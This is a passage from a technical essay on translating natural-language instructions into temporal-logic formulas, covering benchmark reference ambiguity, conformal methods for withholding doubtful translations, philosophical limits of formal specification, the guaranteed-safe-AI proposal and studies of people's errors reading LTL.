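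Valid syntax is much easier to achieve than correct meaning. When Andresel and colleagues gave the small model Mistral-7B all of LTLGUARD's aids, the share of syntactically valid formulas rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% of the formulas were correct. Their highest correctness rate on the same 70 requirements was 78.6%, with the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

### A reference formula is one reading

To calculate such percentages, researchers usually compare each translation with a reference formula written by an expert, and count it as correct if the two are logically equivalent. Newcomb and Ochoa were more lenient and treated their own formulas as guides. The percentages therefore measure agreement with the person who wrote the references.

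That person's reading is not always the obvious one. For the sentence "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", Andresel and colleagues' reference formula is G F *safe*, which requires the system to be safe again and again without end. The model wrote F *safe*, the literal meaning of the sentence, and the researchers list it among the ambiguous cases that differ from the expected formula.

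A reference can also be faulty. One of the aerospace requirements says that the system shall compute an angle as a weighted average unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference of Ma and colleagues has the form

G(*dual* → (*average* U (*single* ∨ *gps*))).

But "until" requires *single* or *gps* to become true at some point. A flight on which the GPS signal never returns and the system never switches modules would violate this formula even if every angle were correct. "Unless" does not imply that the exception will occur, yet a translator that left out this requirement would lose a mark.

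Systems can also learn a benchmark's conventions. Andresel and colleagues tested LTLGUARD on 36 difficult requirements from an earlier project and found that 15 had the same structure as examples in their own collection. The system matched 75% of the reference formulas with those examples available and 50% without them. When the researchers accepted plausible alternative readings, the score without the examples rose to 63.9%. For the sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", they changed the formula stored with the retrieved example, and the model's answer changed with it.

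The STL and LTL benchmark that came with NL2TL shows how large this effect may be. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a T5 model fine-tuned for the task gets about 2% of its translations wrong, while GPT-5.2 with twenty examples in its prompt gets 48% wrong. T5 is a small model from years earlier, so it has probably learned how this benchmark resolves unclear sentences rather than become so much better at understanding English. The benchmark also contains 114 sentences that appear with conflicting reference formulas, and a translator that gives one answer per sentence cannot match both.

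*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about. Its dataset includes two reference formulas wherever a phrase like "every agent" has two readings. This is fairer to the translator, but a robot can follow only one formula, and the dataset doesn't indicate which reading a particular user would mean.

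### Two signs of a doubtful formula

If translations are often wrong, a system should at least withhold the suspect ones. SCP-NL2TL adds this ability to any translator. It needs only the user's instruction and the translator's formulas, and it gives each formula two scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspect formulas.

The back-translation score, *S*<sub>bt</sub>, compares the formula with the instruction. GPT-5.2 translates the formula into English, and GPT-5.4 rates how well the translation matches the instruction in logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. *S*<sub>bt</sub> is 1 minus the average rating, and a formula with invalid syntax scores 1. Here only software processes the back-translation, though a system could also show it to the user.

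The self-consistency score, *S*<sub>sc</sub>, measures how much the translator's output varies in meaning when it translates the same instruction repeatedly. The program requests five translations and groups the equivalent ones. *S*<sub>sc</sub> is 1 minus the largest group's share, so it is 0 if all five are equivalent and 0.2 if only four are. The grouping has to ignore differences in form. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate of the six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested but also the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. The final score is the average of *S*<sub>bt</sub> and *S*<sub>sc</sub>.

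In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the instruction is that if *p* then *q*, and "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The translator produced G<sub>[3,12]</sub>(*p* → *q*). The four ratings were 95, 70, 40 and 68 out of 100, which gives *S*<sub>bt</sub> = 0.318, and the program withheld the formula. The reference formula is G(*p* → G<sub>[3,12]</sub> *q*), so by that standard the translation was wrong and withholding it was correct. But "this scenario" could easily mean the whole conditional, and on that reading the withheld formula was correct.

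Wang and colleagues use the AUROC to measure how well a score separates wrong translations from right ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong translation is scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| | STL | LTL | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.655 | 0.606 | 0.867 |
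| Back-translation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.871 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.920 |

On STL, each score alone is closer to chance than to perfect accuracy. The formulas were wrong 77.8% of the time when the five translations disagreed and 37.5% of the time when they agreed. Results were better for SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations such as "inside" and "overlapping", but this may be partly because the translator was a model fine-tuned for that logic, with an error rate of about 15%.

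The choice of judge may also matter. Aruta and colleagues compared language models' judgments of translations with those of human experts and found that the strongest proprietary models were the least reliable, because they rejected faithful paraphrases. The open-weight Llama-3.3-70B agreed most closely with the experts. If GPT-5.4 also tends to reject faithful paraphrases, another judge might be better at telling right formulas from wrong ones.

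No judge could find the second fault in the delivery formula this way, because that fault is in the user's own words. If all five translations contain G(cleaning → ¬corridor), *S*<sub>sc</sub> is 0. The back-translation matches the instruction, so *S*<sub>bt</sub> is also close to 0, and the program accepts the formula.

### Setting the threshold

The scores rank formulas from least to most suspect, and the program still has to decide where to stop accepting them. It needs a calibration set, a collection of instructions whose translations somebody has already marked as right or wrong. For *n* calibration cases and a risk budget α, Wang and colleagues choose the highest threshold τ for which

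(*N*(τ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *N*(τ) is the number of wrong formulas with a score of τ or less.

With 199 calibration cases and a budget of 5%, the condition is (*N* + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, so *N* can be at most 9. The program goes down the list from the least suspect formula and stops before admitting a tenth error. Suppose it has accepted 120 of the 199 formulas by then. After that, it returns any new formula whose score is no higher than the threshold and withholds the rest.

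The method comes with a theorem. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, the probability that its formula is both wrong and accepted is at most α. Exchangeable means that every order of the 200 cases is equally likely, so that nothing about the new one sets it apart. The proof is short:

1. Put the new case together with the 199 others. Let each of the 200 take a turn as the new case, with the threshold set from the remaining 199.
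2. Call a case a failure if its formula is wrong and the program accepts it on its turn.
3. The remaining 199 cases contain at most nine errors at or below the threshold. Any failure must therefore be among the ten least suspect errors of all 200, so there are at most ten failures.
4. The real new case is equally likely to be any of the 200. Its chance of being a failure is at most 10/200, or 5%.

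The proof doesn't require good scores. With poor scores, the program reaches its tenth error sooner and withholds more formulas, but the limit still holds.

The 5% is a joint risk, meaning wrong formulas as a share of all instructions, including those for which the program returned nothing. A program that refuses every instruction therefore has a joint risk of zero. A user who has received a formula would want to know the error rate among accepted formulas, which can be higher. At 60% acceptance, a 5% joint risk permits 0.05/0.60, or about 8%, of the accepted formulas to be wrong, and at 20% acceptance it permits 25%.

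The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A hospital that calibrates once may get an unlucky threshold and exceed its allowed error rate for as long as it uses that threshold.

Sometimes no threshold works, because many formulas share the lowest (best) score and the program must accept all of them or none. Self-consistency with five samples can take only a few values, so such ties occur easily. In one set of 600 STL cases, the lowest budget it could meet was 27%, which implies that 161 wrong formulas shared the best score. It therefore had to refuse everything under a 10% budget. Averaging it with the finer-grained back-translation score solved the problem.

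### What the procedure accepted

With a 10% budget and all difficulty levels pooled, SCP-NL2TL accepted 88.9% of the SpaTiaL formulas, 34.7% of the STL formulas and none of the LTL formulas, over half of which were wrong. For STL, random selection could have accepted about a fifth of the formulas within the same budget and a perfect score a little over 60%, so the actual result is closer to chance. Up to 29% of the accepted STL formulas could be wrong (the budget divided by the acceptance rate), compared with 11% for SpaTiaL. An engineer would get a formula for about one STL instruction in three and would still have to check it.

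Wang and colleagues tested SCP-NL2TL on three difficulty levels of STL with six budgets each, and its average joint risk was always below the budget or within one standard error of it. A more common calibration rule, which controls how often a set of candidates includes the right answer, used the same scores but exceeded the budget in 13 of the 18 settings. On the middle level with a 5% budget, this rule's joint risk was 37.1%, compared with 4.6% for SCP-NL2TL. SCP-NL2TL can therefore control risk even with a bad translator, but it does so by refusing most inputs.

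### Asking for help instead of refusing

A refusal leaves the user without a plan. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, try to resolve the doubt instead. Their program builds the formula one symbol at a time:

1. GPT-4o receives the instruction and the formula so far and proposes the next operator or proposition, ten times.
2. The program discards invalid proposals, merges synonyms such as "red box" and "red package", and keeps every option whose share of the answers reaches a calibrated cut-off.
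3. If one option is left, it goes into the formula.
4. If several are left, DeepSeek-V3 answers the same question, and the program keeps only the options that pass the cut-off for both models.
5. If there are still several, the user chooses. If none is right, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

Suppose the formula so far is F(lab, the cut-off is 0.3, and GPT-4o proposes ∧ six times and → four times, so both symbols pass. DeepSeek-V3 proposes ∧ nine times and → once, so only ∧ remains. Choosing → would lead to F(lab → F ward), the formula that the vacuity check found to be faulty.

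The program sets the cut-off using calibration cases whose correct formulas are known. For each case, it finds the smallest share that the correct symbol received at any step from either model. With 200 cases and a target of 95% correct translations, it sets the cut-off so that this share is at or above it in at least 191 cases. Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that the program then reaches its target if new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration cases and the user always picks the right option when it is available.

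They tested it on 1,000 instructions they had generated for a robot with four skills: moving, picking up, putting down and taking a picture.

| Target | Correct, with the second model | Formulas that needed the user | Correct, without the second model | Formulas that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

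The results are close to the targets, and with the second model, the user doesn't have to answer most of the questions. These figures are weak evidence about whether the method would beat SCP-NL2TL on the same material, because the instructions cover a narrow range and most of them were evidently easy for GPT-4o.

The two programs also differ in what they guarantee. SCP-NL2TL limits the errors it lets through, while ConformalNL2LTL guarantees a share of correct formulas, which is more useful to somebody who needs the robot to work. But the stronger guarantee relies on a user who can choose between ∧ and → in an unfinished formula, and translation was meant to spare users from having to read temporal logic. Distinguishing traces would not help the user choose, since an unfinished formula does not yet allow or forbid any trace. And if GPT-4o generates the same wrong symbol ten times, the user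 is not consulted.

### New users and new sites

Both guarantees assume that new instructions resemble the calibration cases and that their correct formulas follow the same conventions. A new user can break the second assumption with an ordinary instruction. Sundarsingh and colleagues describe a robot that must avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while" delivering a pass from a house to an office. They took this to mean that the delivery may start before the robot reaches the street. Someone else might expect the delivery to start only afterwards, which would require a different formula. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that translation may get worse if someone other than the robot's user supplied the calibration cases.

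Wang and colleagues add a filter that rejects unfamiliar instructions before translation. The filter converts each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together, and measures its average distance to the nearest instructions in a reference set. It rejects the instruction if fewer than about 5% of a separate calibration sample lie at least that far away. An instruction drawn from the same distribution as the calibration sample has at most a 5% chance of being rejected.

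Wang and colleagues tested the filter by calibrating the program on one difficulty level of STL and using it on another, with a joint risk budget of 10%. The joint risk exceeded the budget in four of the six combinations without the filter and in only one with it. In that one, the filter refused only 2.6% of the instructions, and the threshold would have withheld all of those anyway, so the risk stayed at 15.1%. Even when the level did not change, a fixed threshold produced joint risks of 12.5% and 13.7% on two of the three levels. This can happen because the guarantee holds only on average.

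The filter's only input is the sentence, so it cannot detect when a new user means something different by the same words. Suppose staff at one hospital want the robot to leave the corridor as soon as cleaning starts, while staff at another want it to finish crossing. Both say "stay out of the corridor while it is being cleaned". The embeddings are identical, and the filter accepts the instruction at both hospitals. A formula that the first hospital marked as correct during calibration would be wrong at the second.

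The second hospital could recalibrate with its own cases, but somebody would have to decide whether each of 199 formulas matches what the staff want, which repeats the original problem 199 times. If each decision took 16 questions about example runs, roughly the average in Roy and Huang's unrestricted tests, the staff would have to answer about 3,200 questions. A hospital group with thousands of later instructions might find that worthwhile, but a household with one robot would not. Having an engineer compare each formula with its sentence would be much quicker, but the engineer would mark G(cleaning → ¬corridor) as correct, and the program could keep accepting that formula while staying within its 5% limit.

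## The case that notation cannot settle intent

The engineer in the last example compares a formula with a sentence, finds that they agree, and approves a rule that the user doesn't want. According to a line of argument from the 1980s, this kind of mistake is unavoidable because every check on a formula compares it with another description, such as a sentence, a second formula or a simulated run, and a user's intent is not a description. Some versions conclude only that no one can be certain a formula matches the intent, while others concern formulas that stay wrong however carefully anyone reads them.

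### What a proof compares

Suppose a programmer wants to split a number *C* into two factors and writes the specification *A* × *B* = *C*. She correctly proves that her program satisfies it, but when she enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, she gets 1 and 14. She adds the conditions *A* ≠ 1 and *B* ≠ 1, and her next program returns −1 and −14.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith uses this example to argue that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He would call it a proof of "relative consistency". If the proof fails, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program, and in practice people usually adjust both until they are consistent.

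Both descriptions also depend on a model, which keeps some features of the world and leaves out the rest. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen. The people who assessed the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody fired back. Smith sees no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have revealed the problem, since the designers would have based both on a model that left out the moon. He adds that logicians have a precise theory of how a description relates to a model, but nobody has one of how a model relates to the world.

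Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but cannot guarantee how a program will perform, since a program has physical effects when a machine runs it. A robot's real traces may therefore differ from those in the planner's model. This differs from a mismatch between *S*, the traces a formula allows, and *I*, those the user would accept. The programmer with the factors would have had the same trouble even on a perfectly reliable computer.

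Fetzer's article drew angry replies. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published the article, objected that program verification does not aim at an absolute guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise gave a fuller answer in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He argued that all applied mathematics has a gap between the model and the thing modelled, and that there is usually no way to prove that the two fit, though people can still have good evidence that they do. The mathematician Richard Dudley made a similar point in a letter that Barwise printed. He noted that one can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to have proved where it will be.

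I think this sufficiently answers Fetzer and the part of Smith's argument about proof. But Barwise was less confident about whole systems. He wrote that showing a system does what people need also requires modeling its surroundings and its user, including her beliefs and desires, which he considered far harder than modeling the solar system. Many supposed bugs in released programs are really situations or uses that nobody anticipated. His reply is therefore weakest on intent.

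### Requirements about the world

In 1997, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published a scheme that shows where the world enters the argument. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course notes, gives their definitions. A requirement is a property the customer wants the environment to have. A domain assumption describes how the environment behaves with or without the machine. A specification is a desired property that engineers can implement directly, so for a robot it may mention only what the robot can sense or control. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes the relationship as

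{specification, assumptions, domain properties} ⊨ requirement,

where ⊨ means that the requirement is true whenever everything on the left is. Domain properties are facts such as natural laws, while assumptions may turn out false. The left side must also be consistent, since contradictory statements imply every requirement.

Suppose the delivery robot has a scale in its tray. Its task then looks like this:

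| Part | For the delivery |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The ward staff receive the sample from the lab |
| Specification | F(lab ∧ loaded ∧ F(ward ∧ open)), where *loaded* is true when the scale reads at least 50 grams and *open* is true when the tray is open |
| Assumptions | The scale reads 50 grams only if a sample is on the tray; the lab staff load the right sample; nobody removes it on the way; somebody in the ward takes it out |

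If a technician rests a coffee cup on the tray, the first assumption is false. The robot takes the coffee to the ward and satisfies the formula. Reading the formula and the definition of *loaded* will not reveal the mistake, because both are exactly as the engineer intended and neither states the false assumption.

Software can test what follows from the assumptions in reactive synthesis, such as G F ¬cleaning, because they relate propositions to one another over time. The assumption about the scale relates a proposition to an object for which the software has no symbol, so a realizability test will never check it.

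Such assumptions have caused trouble in real machines. Van Lamsweerde discusses an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. Its braking logic may have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. But on a wet runway, a plane can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning. A specification that mentioned only the wheels could have been formally correct and still have failed to protect the people on board.

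van Lamsweerde's reply is that engineers can question assumptions systematically, by a method called obstacle analysis. They take an assumption, negate it, and look for conditions that would make the negation true. His example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. The negation is that the engine speeds up with nobody pressing the pedal. Starting the air conditioning can cause exactly that, so on a hot day the handbrake might release while the driver is not trying to leave. The engineers can exclude that case or have the driver press a button instead.

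For the delivery, the same method leads from "the scale reads 50 grams without a sample" to two possible causes, a coffee cup or a sample left over from an earlier trip. But somebody has to know that air conditioners affect engines, or that technicians put cups on trays. van Lamsweerde admits that air conditioning seems to have nothing to do with handbrakes. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that validation depends heavily on such knowledge.

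Zave writes that the scheme makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering is complete, which is true relative to a stated requirement. If the sample must also arrive cold and nobody has said so, the engineers can state every assumption, complete the argument, and still deliver a warm sample. The scheme lets engineers check the formula against the requirement, but the requirement is itself a sentence that someone has to compare with the user's intent.

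### Symbols and the things they stand for

Zave and Jackson call the informal description of what a basic term means its designation. An engineer can define one term formally using others, for example by making *delivered* true when the robot is in the ward, the tray is open and *carrying* was true on arrival. But *carrying* needs a meaning too. The chain of definitions, and with it formal analysis, has to end at terms that someone explains in ordinary words and links to sensors.

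A missing proposition is a worse problem than a badly grounded one. Suppose a robot makes the same movements at the same times in two runs, but carries the sample in only one. If the only propositions are *lab*, *ward*, *corridor* and *cleaning*, both runs produce the same trace, so any formula built from those propositions is either true of both runs or false of both. The user accepts one run and rejects the other, so no formula in that vocabulary can match the intent. Reading the formula more carefully would not help, and a better translator would help only if it added a proposition.

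Smith's remarks on traffic lights show what happens when the proposition exists but its grounding is wrong. Many lights detect waiting traffic with metal detectors under the road, and bicycles often contain too little iron to set them off. The rule G(waiting → F green), meaning that whoever waits eventually gets a green light, may be what the town wants. But the light can stay red all night for a cyclist without violating the rule, because *waiting* never becomes true.

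This objection has a practical answer, which is that engineers can test groundings one at a time and measure how often they fail. Suppose that the hatch is empty on 5% of the robot's visits to the lab, that the scale wrongly reports a load on 2% of those visits, and that it correctly detects a real sample 99% of the time. The proportion of departures with an empty tray is then

(0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0011,

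or about one in 940. A hospital can decide whether that is good enough, and can reuse the result for every formula that contains *loaded*. The figure covers only the conditions of the test, however. A town that tested its detectors with cars and lorries would have found them excellent.

### Wishes outside the logic

Even with the right propositions, a logic may be unable to express a wish. Suppose an operator wants the robot to report its position at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and doesn't mind whether it also reports at odd steps. An obvious attempt is

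report ∧ G(report → X X report).

This is too strict because a robot that makes one extra report at step 1 must then report at every odd step after that.

Wolper's *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983) proved that no other LTL formula over *report* works either. The proof uses traces in which the robot reports at every step except one. The operator accepts such a trace only when the missing step is odd. But a formula with *n* "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces in which the missing step comes after step *n*. Without any "next", for example, a formula can't distinguish a trace missing step 1 from one missing step 2, because repeating a state doesn't change the truth value of a formula built from the other operators. Each added "next" extends the range of missing steps the formula can distinguish by one. A formula with three of them gives the same result whether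 step 4 or step 5 is missing, so it must be wrong in one of those cases.

The engineer can get round this with one extra proposition, *tick*, that alternates between true and false:

tick ∧ G(tick ↔ X ¬tick) ∧ G(tick → report).

De Giacomo and Vardi's linear dynamic logic, which adds regular expressions to temporal logic, can express the wish without this device. Wolper's result is therefore a weak objection to formal specification in general, but it does show that even the best formula available in a language can fail to express what the user wants.

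Some wishes concern many runs together. "No more than one delivery in a hundred should be late" is neither true nor false of a single trace, so it does not correspond to any set of acceptable traces. Probabilistic logics can state such limits, but van Lamsweerde notes that they make specifications and the arguments for them much more complicated, and that engineers have little support for handling them.

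Preferences are harder to handle. Suppose a user would accept any of three routes to the ward. One takes six minutes along a quiet corridor, another takes four minutes past sleeping patients, and the last takes fifteen minutes through the basement. The user prefers them in that order. A formula that allows all three and nothing else matches exactly what the user would accept, but the planner may send the robot through the basement every day. Adding a ten-minute limit would prevent this, but it would make the formula too strict on a day when the other two routes are closed.

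The usual remedy is to put the preferences into a cost function. Robustness won't work, because the margin by which the robot avoids being late to an empty ward doesn't matter. A cost function that adds one unit per minute and three units for passing the patients ranks the routes correctly, at 6, 7 and 15. If passing the patients adds one unit instead of three, the first two routes switch places. The user therefore has to check the weights as well as the formula, since the weights don't appear in the formula.

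### What nobody thought to say

Smith imagines a company that orders refrigerators from an outside supplier. The contract specifies an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a maximum of 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A very cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a machine that throws objects across the kitchen whenever someone opens the door. The contract is also too strict, because a customer could unplug the refrigerator, or put a working toaster inside it, and complain that the temperature has left the permitted range.

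Smith thinks it is generally impossible to write down everything one wants. Contracts between people work because the people who interpret them share a background of common sense, which computer programs in 1985 lacked. Language models have since acquired much of it. One could probably point out that a refrigerator shouldn't throw things and that a delivery robot should check its tray. This makes Smith's examples much less persuasive, because everyone agrees on the answers once the questions are raised. Common sense helps less with the robot that is halfway down the corridor when cleaning starts, because sensible people could want it to do different things.

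The people involved may also want incompatible things. Smith describes a chain of instructions that starts with a population that wants peace and ends with a technician who programs a response to the difference between two voltages. He asks whose intention counts if a correct system is one that does what was intended. In the hospital, the nurse may want the sample as soon as possible and the cleaner may want an empty corridor. Somebody still has to decide what counts as "the user's intent".

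*Beyond Spec Conformance* (Klimis, 2026) proposes treating such expectations as formal objects separate from the specification. People look at examples of a system's behaviour and say whether they expected each one and how confident they are. The logic has three values, "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown", so a user need not have an opinion about every trace.

Klimis tried this on a small web service he had built to obey its written specification while breaking several conventions that programmers rely on. He played three kinds of programmer himself and judged 21 recorded exchanges, from which he derived 15 expectations. The service met 42% of them, weighted by confidence, although it scored 89% on the basic rules of its domain. Since he chose the faults and supplied the judgments, these numbers don't measure how often real systems disappoint their users. Still, no specification could have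 satisfied all three roles, because when a program tried to update an item that didn't exist, one role expected an error and another expected the service to create the item and report that it had done so.

The method reveals only the expectations that somebody voices in response to an example. A hospital that showed its staff 21 deliveries on quiet mornings would learn nothing about the corridor. Users also revise their requests after they see what a formula implies. Ye and Yin, whose system depends on this, caution that a user's acceptance does not formally prove that the formula matches the intent.

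### Traffic law as a test case

Traffic law should be unusually easy to formalise, because legislators have written it down, millions of people follow it, and courts have spent decades interpreting it. If engineers still have to invent part of its content, a spoken request to a robot is unlikely to be any more complete.

Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated a set of German motorway rules. The statute alone was not precise enough, so they also used the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. German law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. To turn this into a proposition with a definite truth value, one has to calculate a distance. If the follower drives at speed *v* and the leader at speed *u*, and they can brake at rates *b* and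 *c*, the follower needs a gap of about

*vr* + *v*²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*,

where *r* is the follower's reaction time. Let both cars travel at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour:

| Reaction time | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 metres |
| 0.3 seconds | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 9 metres |
| 1 second | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 41 metres |

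The legal sentence fits all three rows. A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds might keep a gap of nine metres and still stop in time, but frighten the driver in front.

The rule also needs an exception. When another car cuts in, the driver behind is left with too small a gap through no fault of their own. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore excuse the driver for a short time afterwards, and someone has to decide how long. Their rule against unnecessary braking similarly needs a threshold for braking hard and a way to recognise a good reason for it. Whoever writes the formula must settle these matters in advance for every case, whereas a judge can settle them after the event, knowing the details.

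They evaluated the finished rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Such recordings are a useful check, because a formula that nearly all ordinary driving violated would be suspect. But when a recorded driver violates a formula, the driver may have broken the law or the formula may be stricter than the law, and the recording can't show which. Saha and colleagues' test on Virginia's driving law has the same problem, because the human judges' doubts may have been about the formulas or about the statute.

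A legislature could remove the doubt by adopting the formula, with its numbers, as the law. The two would then match because the law had changed to fit the formula. Similarly, a private user who has never thought about how quickly a robot should leave a corridor may simply adopt a proposed limit of 30 seconds. In that case the notation does settle the intent, although the user may reconsider after watching a robot take 29 seconds to get out of a cleaner's way.

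### Evidence without proof

Together, these arguments leave little hope of proving that a specification matches what someone wants. Smith did not conclude that specifications are useless, because he thought attempts at proof often expose careless thinking. He also observed that people accept most programs because the programs have worked reliably in their real surroundings for some time. Validation in this sense is empirical and a matter of degree.

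If the true rate of unacceptable deliveries were 1%, the chance of seeing 300 acceptable ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hospital that has watched 300 deliveries without an objection can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, if future deliveries resemble those it watched and the staff would have noticed a problem. But the hospital learns mainly about the robot's actual behaviour this way, and much less about the other traces that the formula allows.

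A more promising approach is to specify less. Consider the rule

G(near → slow),

where *near* is true when a person is within a metre and *slow* is true when the robot moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second. As a description of the delivery it is hopeless, since a parked robot satisfies it. As a description of one hazard it is easy to check, because it forbids exactly the traces in which the robot moves fast near a person. Nobody has to think about samples or cleaners to decide whether that is right. If the planner receives this rule together with the delivery formula, a mistake in the delivery formula may cost the hospital a sample, but the robot will still slow down for people.

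The earlier objections also apply to the small rule G(near → slow), though less can go wrong. *Near* depends on a sensor that must recognise a child or a person under a blanket. The robot must be able to brake in time when someone steps out of a doorway. The list of hazards may also be incomplete, since a robot that stops in front of a fire door and blocks it still satisfies the rule. Engineers can test the sensor and the brakes, but the list of hazards depends on what people think of, and the designers of the radar at Thule did not anticipate echoes from the moon.

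Even a hazard that everyone recognises can be difficult to state formally. In their experiment on reading STL, Hurley and colleagues used winning a simple game as the intent because it has an exact definition. They contrast it with wishes that are harder to codify, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". Although that request concerns a single hazard, an engineer would have to decide on a distance, a speed and perhaps what a cyclist is likely to do next.

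### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The same questions now matter for AI systems with much wider effects than a delivery robot's. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of powerful systems should provide quantitative safety guarantees. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

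This resembles Zave and Jackson's scheme. The world model contains the domain assumptions, and the safety specification states a requirement about the world instead of a rule about the machine's signals. The proposal therefore responds to the second argument, since anyone who doubts the guarantee can examine the assumptions and look for the equivalent of the coffee cup. It outlines ways to construct each component but does not present the problem as solved, and it lists the specification among the main technical challenges.

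Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs concern systems of symbols and not the physical world, and that the threats people fear most are too complex to model. The first objection is essentially Smith's, and Barwise's reply to Fetzer, that a proof relative to a good model is still valuable, applies to it. The second is more serious because, if it is right, there may be no good enough model. Proving that a robot will slow down near people requires a model of a few metres of floor, while proving that an AI system will not cause serious harm requires a definition of harm and a model of nearly everything the system could affect.

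Later research has made formulas easier to produce, but someone still has to approve them. A developer could make approval easier by asking for narrower guarantees, such as limits on what a system may do to a particular power grid. The case for partial specifications would then apply.

Experience is the other source of confidence, but it is harder to get when a failure could do serious harm. The hospital can let its robot make 300 deliveries because a failed delivery does little harm. Smith pointed out in 1985 that nobody could test a missile-defence system in the conditions it was designed for, and that a simulation would not fill the gap, because designers build the simulation from the same kind of model as the specification. The same problem arises with an AI system whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe. Its operators would have to rely on the world model and the specification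 in the very situations where they had never been able to compare either with what happens.

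## Whether people understand individual formulas

A person needs to understand a formula to check it against what the user intended. Since 2020, researchers have tested how well people read formulas and how well they translate intentions into them, using short formulas about coloured lights and a robotic locomotive. Even people who use temporal logic in their research made mistakes, more often when writing formulas than when reading them.

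### The first study of LTL errors

Greenman and colleagues began the work behind *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on LTL in robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake while explaining the logic, and nobody noticed, including the audience members who knew LTL.

Their study had four rounds over two years. In 2020, 90 students in an applied logic course answered questions and wrote new ones for each other, while software gave priority to the questions that caused disagreement. Experts tend to forget what once confused them, so this was a way to find difficulties that an expert might not think of testing. The researchers then gave a selection of the questions to 57 students in 2021, to 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and to 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud. These later rounds had three tasks: deciding whether a formula allows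 a given trace, putting a formula into English, and putting an English sentence into LTL. The share of wrong answers was:

| | Judging a trace | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 14% | 24% | 47% |

The paper has no overall error rate for traces, so the first column shows the number of errors Greenman and colleagues classified, divided by the number of answers.

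Some of the errors in writing formulas came from reasonable readings of the question. For a phrase like "Blue will turn on", the researchers expected F *blue*, which is true if the light is already on. Some students instead wrote formulas that require the light to be off now and come on later. The 57 students gave 18 answers that were correct under a different reading, and leaving these out lowers their error rate from 47% to about 41%.

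### Four common misconceptions

A wrong answer may just be a slip, so the researchers looked for misconceptions about what the logic means. Two of them sorted the answers into categories. Four of the misconceptions they found could easily affect a robot's task.

The most common writing error was a missing "always". Every writing question drew at least one answer of this kind. In the delivery task, it would turn G(cleaning → ¬corridor) into

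cleaning → ¬corridor,

which concerns only position 0. The trace { }, {corridor, cleaning}, with the last state repeating, satisfies this formula because nobody is cleaning at the start. The robot may therefore use the corridor during cleaning at any later time.

Readers more often made the opposite error and assumed an "always" that was not there. The formula *red* → X X X *red* concerns only the first and fourth states, but four of the researchers and four of the 11 students read it as a rule for every state. Someone who leaves out "always" when writing and assumes it when reading will think their own formula is correct, so rereading it is a poor check.

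Another misconception is that φ U ψ doesn't require ψ to happen. Suppose a robot has to stay at its dock until someone calls it, and an engineer writes

dock U called.

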